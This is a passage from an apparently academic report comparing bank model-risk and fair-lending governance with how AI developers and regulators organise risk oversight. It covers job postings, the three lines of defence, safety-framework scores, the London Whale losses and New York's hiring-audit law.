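Job advertisements show what employers want, which surveys of departments leave out. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 1,143 American privacy job postings from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025. Just over half mentioned artificial intelligence, and 68 had "AI" in the job title. Some employers had extended an existing job, turning a "Global Privacy Counsel" into a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

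The researchers then used software to group postings with similar wording into 18 topics. One topic had vocabulary close to a validator's, including "model", "risk", "monitoring" and "deployment". It covered 3.85 per cent of the postings, or about 44 jobs. Some of these might suit a former validator, but "consulting" and "clients" were also typical words, so many of the employers may have been advisory firms.

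Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs. Their data support that but cannot show that privacy is the main route into AI governance. They searched for privacy job titles and kept only postings that described privacy duties, which, as they acknowledge, excluded most of the jobs a model validator would apply for. They also did not compare these postings with those for other professional jobs, and by 2025 advertisements for all sorts of work mentioned AI.

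Some employers explicitly ask for bank experience. LPL Financial, an American brokerage firm, advertised for a head of AI governance on the job site Jobverse and required at least five years in financial services and thorough knowledge of model risk management and fair lending. The person hired would ensure that AI systems complied with SR 11-7 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, keep an inventory of models, set validation standards and deal with examiners. Banks were already doing most of this work before it was called AI governance, though the job also covers an ethics board and generative AI.

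Advertisements like this show that financial firms treat AI governance as an extension of model risk management, but not that the practice has spread to other industries. An advertisement from a hospital chain or a retailer that asked for experience with SR 11-7 would be much better evidence of that spread, because no examiner would have required it.

### Lloyds puts its validators in charge

Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, gave its model risk office ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI, according to the Risk.net article *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. Suzanne Brink, the bank's head of responsible AI, said "true accountability" lay with the second line, in the model risk office. Britain's broader definition of a model may have made that office a natural choice.

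Lloyds Banking Group's recruitment fits this account. In May 2025 it advertised for an *AI Risk Oversight Senior Manager*, offering up to £140,040 in London. The job was to lead a team, described as newly established, that would sit in the model risk office and oversee AI across the group. Another of the bank's advertisements for AI risk work asks for experience in "model risk, AI governance, compliance, or technology risk", so even a bank that had put its validators in charge was willing to hire people who had never been validators.

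Brink's own team is elsewhere in the bank, in its AI Centre of Excellence, and has recruited from a wider range of fields. Financial IT's *Lloyds Expands Responsible AI Expertise as It Advances Its AI Journey* names two of the new staff. Claire Schrader had worked in the FBI's counterintelligence division and in the bank's security office, and Chiara Picardi specialises in AI safety and security. So people and ideas are also moving into banks from the fields that compete with them for influence over AI governance.

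Banks may not have many validators to spare. Another Risk.net article, *From gatekeeper to coach*, describes model risk teams coping with cuts to their resources while taking on AI models. These cuts might push experienced validators towards jobs outside banking, or simply reduce the number of validators.

### Where people from banking have gone

The documented careers led to software companies, standards work, teaching, and the board of one frontier AI developer. These careers are not a representative sample, and nobody knows how many others led elsewhere.

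Kristof Horompoly is the clearest example of someone taking bank experience to a software company. He held risk and quantitative jobs at Bank of America and Morgan Stanley and led responsible AI teams at JPMorgan Chase and PayPal, according to a speaker biography from Informa Connect, which runs conferences for risk managers. In June 2024 ValidMind, whose software helps companies document and validate their models, announced that it had hired him from JPMorgan to lead its work on AI risk.

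A vendor can spread a practice further than a single employer can. If the software has a field for an independent validator, every customer has to name one, even if nobody there has read SR 11-7. But Jonas Jacobi, ValidMind's chief executive, described the product in the same announcement as a way for "any regulated company" to use AI safely, and such companies are already used to documenting their work for regulators. Horompoly's move shows bank expertise entering the market for AI governance software, but not that it has reached companies without such regulators.

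Patrick Hall teaches at George Washington University, does research supporting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and works with fair-lending and AI risk advisory firms, according to a biography in UNC Charlotte's *Business, Industry and Government Partners*. Hall also co-wrote the article on fair lending and machine learning that NIST cites in its Playbook, and this connection may explain how the article came to NIST's attention. The biography mentions advisory work but no job in a bank's risk department, so Hall's career is better evidence that fair-lending methods have spread to AI governance than that bank employees have moved into it.

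The Charlotte page lists the partners of an AI programme at the University of North Carolina. Besides Hall, they include a mathematician from NIST, a model risk manager from Truist Bank, and Aijun Zhang, who heads machine learning and validation engineering in Wells Fargo's model risk department. Zhang and Agus Sudjianto, a former head of model risk at Wells Fargo, helped create PiML, free software for building and testing machine learning models whose workings people can understand. Anyone can use PiML, including developers who have never worked in a bank, though it is unclear how many of them do.

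Tanveer Bhatti, a former global head of model risk management at Citi who later held a similar post at Revolut, sits on Rutgers Business School's *MQF Industry Board*, which advises its master's programme in quantitative finance. Bhatti is also an independent member of the Bank of England's AI Consortium. *AI Consortium participants* also lists Commerzbank's head of model risk, a public policy head from Amazon Web Services and a co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. Bank risk managers and people from technology companies can learn from each other there, but a list of names doesn't show what anyone learned.

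### OpenAI's appointments

The most prominent bank-trained risk manager in AI governance is Robin Vince, the chairman and chief executive of the American bank BNY. He joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial counterpart, OpenAI Group. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his posts included chief risk officer. David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, joined the boards at the same time.

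Vince's board seat gives him access to decisions about risk, but it is not evidence that he has changed any. The OpenAI Foundation introduced both men mainly as leaders who had taken large institutions through technological change, and mentioned Vince's time as chief risk officer once, in a list of former posts. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want them, since it sells to businesses, including banks. A bank's chief risk officer deals with bad loans and market losses as well as faulty models, so even a director who drew heavily on that experience might not ask for anything like model validation.

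OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness, the executive responsible for preparing for severe risks from its models. He had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, another AI developer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. A head of preparedness has much more say than a part-time director in how the company tests a model. Bankers may come to oversee this work while AI safety specialists do it, but two appointments at one company are too few to establish a pattern.

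It is unclear how many bank-trained risk and compliance staff work at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Google and Meta probably employ some, since both are large and handle payments. But these staff would have little influence on AI governance unless they worked on it and had the authority to change it.

### How professions spread norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike, even when this does not make them more efficient. One cause is coercion by governments or by organisations they depend on. Another is imitation, because managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that look successful. The third, which DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, comes mainly from the professions. People who trained in the same way and belong to the same associations tend to share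 an idea of how to do the job properly, and they take it with them when they change employer. Companies strengthen this pressure when they all hire from the same small pool.

All three can produce the same document, such as an inventory of an organization's models. A bank may keep one because examiners ask for it, and a retailer may start one because its managers copied NIST's Playbook. A hospital may keep one because a former validator persuaded it that competent people manage models this way, in which case the profession has spread the norm. The claim that bank-trained staff are shaping AI governance depends mostly on cases like the hospital's.

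DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike if they relied heavily on credentials in hiring and if their managers were active in professional associations. The privacy profession is stronger than bank risk management on both counts. Yener and colleagues found the IAPP's main privacy certificate in 373 of their 1,143 postings, though its newer AI governance certificate appeared in only 16. Advisers to the IAPP's AI Governance Center have included lawyers from OpenAI, Cohere, Oracle and Adobe. Bank risk managers have their own associations and conferences, but the networks around Bhatti and Horompoly still consist largely of people in finance.

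There is also some evidence that privacy staff bring their methods with them. Sentinella and colleagues report that organisations whose AI governance grew out of privacy often add questions about AI to their existing privacy impact assessments, the forms staff complete before using personal data in a new way. IBM adapted the system it had built to track those assessments. If validators had set up these programmes, they would probably have put more emphasis on testing models independently and comparing their results with what happened later.

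To confirm the same process for bank risk managers, researchers would need dated career histories of AI governance staff at companies outside finance, and each company's AI policies from before and after those hires. They could look for practices that are typical of banks and unusual elsewhere, such as an independent reviewer who can block a model from use, or a fixed date for revalidating it. They could then compare these companies with similar ones that hired from privacy or security.

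The order of events would matter, because a company that has already decided to copy the banks may hire a banker to do it. Meeting minutes or interviews with the people involved might establish who first proposed validating models independently. Researchers could also check back after the banker had left. If the company still followed the practice, and one of its privacy lawyers then introduced it at a new employer, it would have become a norm that no longer depended on people from banks.

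## Policy comparisons: AI developers measured against bank risk management

Frontier AI developers could organise themselves like banks without hiring bankers. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and other developers followed. Outsiders who search these documents find few of the posts a bank would have, such as a chief risk officer or an internal auditor. Researchers who study the companies have favoured bank-style organisation much more than the companies have.

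### Three lines of defence at an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) includes an organisation chart for AI companies based on how banks divide risk management duties into three lines. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found no earlier proposal detailed enough to act on. NIST's Playbook, for instance, recommends the three lines without explaining how to set them up.

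| Line | Who would do it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Product heads and research leads, under the chief technology officer and chief scientific officer | Identify, estimate and reduce the risks of the models they build |
| Second | A risk team under a chief risk officer, and a legal and compliance team | Advise the builders, monitor their risk management and challenge it |
| Third | An internal audit team under a chief audit executive | Tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs |

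The chart puts the head of alignment in the first line. An alignment team, which works to make a model behave as its developers intend, helps to build the model, though outsiders might see the team as the company's internal critics. A bank would not normally let the people who build a model validate it. Schuett also advises against giving second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

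Under this plan, the people who build a model also do most of the risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The risk team supports them and tracks figures such as the number of incidents. Auditors may commission their own tests, but they don't have to. Schuett therefore adopts the banks' organisational structure but leaves out independent validation, which is central to it.

The three lines model is only partly a banking idea. Schuett calls its origins "opaque" and mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. Bank supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and a British financial regulator was probably among the first to use the term, in 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis and then spread well beyond finance. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their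 organisation followed it. Schuett found no mention of it in the big technology companies' filings to the US securities regulator.

Schuett (2023) later made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Developers often test their own models during training and have strong reasons to release them quickly, so they may play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on discussions of such results. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety policy or only complete the paperwork, and staff could bring concerns to them without going to the press.

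Above all, internal auditors would give the board information that had not passed through the chief executive. Schuett's example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether auditors would have made a difference.

Internal auditors would have slowed OpenAI down. The company spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that took weeks or months longer to fix. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people know both auditing and AI, so it is hard to fill these posts from banks or elsewhere.

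### A framework from several industries

The research group SaferAI wanted developers to adopt risk management methods as well as organisational structures. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticised developers' safety policies for generally ignoring the existing literature on risk management. Their framework starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. They would prefer to express it as a probability and a severity, and they think regulators should set it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

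Nobody can observe such a probability directly, so the developer needs indirect measures. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get round them. The developer sets in advance the level the control indicator must reach if the risk indicator reaches a certain level. If the developer can't meet that requirement, it has to stop development until it can.

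Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer wants to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. Experts work through the steps of a cyberattack and estimate how much a model would help with each. They conclude that once a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer needs "security level 3" protection against theft of the model. Any two of the risk limit, the capability score and the security level determine the third. A developer that wants to release a more capable model with the same security has to accept more risk, and under this framework it would have to say so. The framework also depends on experts estimating such probabilities well enough, which they may not be able to do.

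Operational risk departments in banks also use key risk indicators. But Campos and colleagues credit aviation and nuclear power for their approach to modelling risk, in which engineers trace the paths that lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood of each step. They refer to finance mainly in the part on governance, where they mention the risk committees on the boards of financial firms and take their definition of risk culture from the European Central Bank. They also want a chief risk officer who challenges decisions about risk but does not make them, which is close to the role of the second line in a bank.

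Even in the governance part, much comes from general rules for listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange requires internal audit, so a developer that listed its shares there would need internal auditors even if it took nothing from bank practice.

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI developers may learn more from finance than from the nuclear industry. Nuclear technology changes slowly, while a trading floor can lose millions in seconds and AI developers release a new model every few months. The commentary recommends that developers copy financial firms by giving each type of risk an owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. It suggests drawing on environmental risk management to address harm to society, because most risk management exists to protect the organisation that practises it.

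Bank risk management has a serious limit as a model for AI developers because it focuses on protecting the company. The bank regulators' 2026 definition of model risk covers only financial consequences, and Schuett found that risk teams at big technology companies worry mostly about lawsuits and reputation. Even an excellent chief risk officer hired from a bank could protect the developer well while giving little thought to anyone else.

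*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank supervisors, who consider harm beyond the individual bank. It adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis and require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. Mehta would require developers to strengthen their safeguards automatically when their models' capabilities grow faster, and would monitor for risks building up at several developers at once. Mehta has a plan to test the system through exercises, but no results yet.

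### How twelve developers scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI then used its framework to score the published policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts, one of which is risk governance. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The last two columns below show single criteria within risk governance.

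| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
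| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its rivals would score 75 per cent on governance, far above the median of 20 per cent. The same exercise for risk analysis gives only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because developers have not adopted practices that banks and other industries worked out long ago, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

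Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its risk officer, but the role is less like a bank's than the score suggests. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes those decisions or challenges them. In a bank, the same person should not do both. OpenAI scored nothing for a risk officer but 90 per cent for its board's safety committee, which can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without consulting its internal safety advisory group.

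The scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. Meta scored zero on internal audit because its AI safety policy gave internal auditors no role, although Schuett reports that the big technology companies all seem to have them. xAI promised to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

SaferAI also scored the companies against its own framework, and Campos and Papadatos, who led the work on the framework, helped with the scoring. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to write the policy that came third. Other assessors look at research and testing as well as promises, and they rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI's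 scores are good evidence that few developers had promised bank-style governance by 2025, but they don't reliably show which developer was safest.

Some promises got vaguer during the study. One version of Google DeepMind's policy named three internal councils that oversaw it, but the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The change left outsiders with less information about whether anyone at the company could challenge a release.

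### New policies and new laws

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

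Making risk tolerance depend on competitors is a retreat by the standards of Campos and colleagues, because such a tolerance is hardly a limit. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite welcomed the removal of some of the old requirements and argued in *responsible scaling policy v3* that they had been distorting the company's safety work.

Other changes brought Anthropic's practices a little closer to a bank's. It now publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent outsiders review them. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review since April and must approve the reviewers. The trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, so managers no longer decide alone who checks their work. But reviewing a report is closer to auditing than to validation, which in a bank could lead to limits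 on a model's use.

Governments have begun to require some governance too. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. These roles nearly match a board and three lines of defence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the assurance results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose who does the work.

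California's SB 53 leaves developers more freedom. The largest must publish a safety framework that covers even models they use only internally, and must describe the governance practices that put it into effect. The law does not require a chief risk officer or internal auditors. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents so that its voluntary policy doesn't have to cover every legal obligation.

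According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, where Schuett works, the developers' own policies served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's rules. California mostly required developers to publish such policies, which the industry was already doing. The European code is much closer to how a bank organises risk management.

### The London Whale

Anyone who wants AI developers to copy banks' risk management has to account for JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Traders in the London arm of its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that others in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. JPMorgan's internal task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published its own report in March.

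JPMorgan limited the office's risk using value at risk (VaR), which it estimated as the daily loss the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office went over its limit. At the end of the month it began using a new VaR model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee. The portfolio was no safer, and the traders kept adding to it.

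The task force found that the new model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to another. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which validated the bank's models, noticed that this manual process was prone to error. The group approved the model anyway, after limited back-testing and under pressure from the office to hurry.

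In May the bank went back to the old model. Staff then discovered that one formula in the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the result half what it should have been. The task force concluded that this error had probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered the VaR.

JPMorgan had validators, risk officers, internal auditors and resident government examiners, and SR 11-7 had been in force since the previous April. Its reviewers found an important weakness but did not provide effective challenge, since the business still got its model on time and the spreadsheets stayed in use. An AI developer with a release date and a close rival would put its reviewers under the same kind of pressure, even if it changed its organisational structure.

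Still, this is one failure at one bank. Banks validated many models that year, and nobody publishes the losses that validators prevented. Better evidence would compare firms with and without the three lines, but Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. Schuett treats past scandals as weak evidence against them and their continued popularity as weak evidence in favour. Critics have also identified faults that fit JPMorgan well, including reviewers who are too close to the people making money and reviewers who see only what the business chooses to show them.

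### Is a weak check better than none?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want, and a clean report then reassures everyone, whether or not the risk is under control.

The evidence for internal audit does little to show whether it reduces risk or only provides comfort. One study that Schuett cites used a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany to compare audited and unaudited units within the same companies. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The risk may have fallen, but the managers could also have perceived a decline because the audit reassured them.

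AI developers have some audits of the kind Power had in mind. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that auditors working to this standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building.

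Cost also pushes developers toward auditing governance rather than models. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts, can delay a release, and goes out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and cause little friction, partly because they do not directly constrain the technology. Gomez and colleagues would combine all three, but a company that wanted an audit mainly for show would have reason to choose only a governance audit.

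Schuett concedes that internal audit may not be enough, but argues that developers "should not skip this obvious first step". Anthropic's experience gives this some support. In 2024 it checked how well it had followed its own policy and published the lapses it found. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. Outsiders would probably never have known about these lapses without the check. But Anthropic itself judged that they posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

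A weak check can do harm when people rely on it to lift a restriction. JPMorgan's old risk model showed that the investment office was over its limit, so senior managers had to cut the positions or take responsibility for raising the limit. The bank then approved a bad replacement model, and the figures no longer showed the problem. An auditor who tells an AI developer's board that the company's tests are unreliable has probably helped, even if they missed a lot. But if the company needs the auditor's approval to release a model, a careless approval may be worse than having no auditor, because other people will stop looking for problems.

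Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, which AI agents may have largely carried out, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work that depended on the research would stop until they could. SR 11-7 called for reviewers who understood the model, whereas this audit would test the developers' own understanding.

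## Interviews and compliance records: fair-lending testing with and without examiners

Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, so outsiders usually learn how a bank's internal checks work only after a disaster like JPMorgan's. Fair lending has become a partial exception. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by Black, Bogen and colleagues, is the first empirical account of how American lenders look for discrimination in the models they use. It draws on interviews with 35 people who build, test or regulate those models.

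Lenders have run fair-lending tests knowing that a government examiner might ask for the results. Since 2023 New York City has required a similar test of hiring software, but no examiner routinely checks. The comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of whether other companies can adopt the banks' methods without the inspections that go with them.

### The interviews

The researchers, who work at universities, Microsoft Research and two non-profit groups, approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts. Thirty-five agreed to interviews of up to an hour each. Eleven were mainly engineers, ten worked for vendors and other outside firms, seven were lawyers and seven were regulators. At least three had worked both as regulators and in industry.

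Interviews like these can show how people do a job and why, but not reliably how common each practice is. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part. People who run a fair-lending programme may also describe it too favourably, although several interviewees harshly criticised their own. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote its rules in April 2026.

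### How lenders test their models

Everyone interviewed at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team, and nearly all believed that regulators expected them to test their models. Companies that the law does not cover do not always have such teams. It does not cover firms that sell credit scores, for example, because they do not lend.

The process usually starts with a risk rating, as model validation does. The closer a model is to the consumer, the more thoroughly the team tests it, so models that approve or price loans get the most testing. Staff then check the model's inputs for protected characteristics and proxies, which are close stand-ins for them. Some lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear connection with creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned from models.

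For the riskiest models, the team also tests for disparate impact, though methods vary widely. Some teams calculate adverse impact ratios, which compare approval rates between groups, and others compare average scores. One lender compared the model's predictions with each group's past defaults. Suppose 6 per cent of its Black borrowers and 4 per cent of its white borrowers had defaulted. A model that predicted the same rates would count as low risk because it did not widen the existing difference. But if the lender had charged Black borrowers more, and the higher payments had pushed some of them into default, the test would not reveal that effect.

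Lenders often have to test for racial disparities without knowing anyone's race. Outside mortgage lending they rarely ask, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The CFPB indicated in a 2014 paper that lenders could use it, which reassured many of them. Black and colleagues treat this as an example of how a clear signal from a regulator can standardise practice. But a lender with an accepted way of estimating race has less reason to collect accurate data.

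If the team finds a disparity, it usually looks for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most interviewees who described this search relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis. If a card model has 20 inputs, the lender retrains it 20 times, leaving out a different input each time, and checks each version's accuracy and gap. This tests 20 of the more than a million possible combinations of inputs. The method suits a simple model in which each variable has a separate effect, but in a complex one the remaining variables can often stand in for the missing one. Several engineers considered drop-one inadequate for modern models, yet a former regulator said companies tended to go no further.

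A few lenders train thousands of candidate models with different designs, then choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the original's. One engineer's team used a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other, and found it far more effective than dropping variables.

### The business makes the decision

A lender that finds a fairer model does not have to use it. The fair-lending team advises, and an executive may decide that the alternative is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. By the standard of SR 11-7, these teams often have the expertise for effective challenge but lack the standing to force a change.

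Much of the argument is about how much accuracy to give up. Lenders often score models from 0 to 1 on how well they separate people who default from people who don't. Some modellers reject an alternative model that scores 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. Two interviewees thought this was inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance slip by more than that before retraining it. One called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". A lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

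Many lenders also bar the people who build models from seeing data on race, and some bar them from seeing the results of the fairness tests. These lenders worry that a builder who knows how a change affects Black applicants could be accused of using race in the design, which would be disparate treatment. One engineer said the fair-lending team would tell the builders to change a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Another engineer left an employer partly because of this separation.

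Some lenders are trying to relax it. At one, builders can use a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race, but the lender limits how often they can run it. A lawyer there explained that with 150 attempts, builders might be able to infer the demographic data.

Lenders manage this separation through the three lines of defence, but its purpose differs from that of independent model validation. Model validators pass their criticisms on to the developers, while the separation in fair lending often keeps criticism from the people who could act on it. An AI company that copied a bank's organisation chart without knowing the reason for each division could make its own testing less useful.

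### Examinations and lawsuits

When the researchers asked why lenders did this work, interviewees mostly talked about regulators. Borrowers can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but examinations seemed to worry lenders more. Examiners can tell a lender to fix weaknesses in its programme, and a lender that doesn't can face formal enforcement. One lawyer said lenders searched for alternatives more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of the risk of litigation.

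Enforcement of federal job discrimination law depends much more on victims coming forward. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission acts almost entirely on complaints, and a rejected applicant can seldom know how an employer's software ranked the others.

The evidence that examinations matter more than lawsuits is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The most direct quotations all come from one lawyer. Others described a general fear of regulators without separating routine examinations from enforcement, and one fair-lending team used each new settlement to argue for higher standards. The researchers also had no comparison group of lenders that faced the same law without examiners. The closest comparison was insurance, where one interviewee saw no regular testing for bias and thought insurers would do it only if they had to. That supports having some legal requirement, with or without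 examiners.

Examiners' expectations can also limit what lenders test for. One engineer said lenders tested mostly for race and sex, and neglected the other characteristics ECOA protects, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Black and colleagues still think supervision is the part of the fair-lending system that other sectors have most neglected. They find it almost completely absent from recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination, and are struck by how little fair-lending experience has influenced the structure of AI regulation. This counts against the claim that banks have shaped AI governance, at least in legislation. They suggest that confidentiality may be one reason, since it lets lenders and examiners talk frankly but keeps everyone else from learning what works.

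They do not recommend copying the entire system. They argue that lawmakers should think harder about how companies will respond to a rule, and set penalties that outweigh the savings from ignoring it. It is harder to decide how detailed the rules should be, because vague expectations let some lenders do the minimum, but a fixed list of approved methods might have ruled out the better ones that a few lenders had found. Supervision also relies heavily on officials' discretion, which a new administration can use differently without changing the law.

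### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of the automated tools they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. These duties do not require an employer to replace a tool that has a bad ratio or to look for a fairer one.

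The law is poor evidence of bankers' influence, since disparate impact came from employment law. It is more useful as a test of what happens when a city requires measurement of disparate impact and then waits for complaints.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents a few months after the city began enforcing the law in July 2023. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit (about 5 per cent) and 13 had posted a notice to candidates (about 3 per cent).

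The other 95 per cent may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors is exempt, and each employer decides for itself whether it meets that test. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or does not use such a tool.

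Few audits had appeared a year later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all those they could find in early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They note that some auditors themselves have argued that the audits are not full evaluations of a hiring tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". As DLA Piper describes the findings, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but operators at the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The department had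 not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which is a small step towards examination. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement. But the department enforces many other laws, so hiring software may not be a priority.

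Examiners are only one of the differences between lending and hiring. Lenders have had fifty years to get used to ECOA, and they can't exempt themselves by giving a credit score slightly less weight. Publication may also discourage employers, because a bad ratio on a company's website could prompt a lawsuit. The two studies also measured different things. If the students had searched banks' websites for fair-lending tests, they would probably have found hardly any, because banks keep them confidential. The contrast is consistent with the view that examiners make companies test, but it shouldn't be attributed entirely to them.

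### Symbolic compliance

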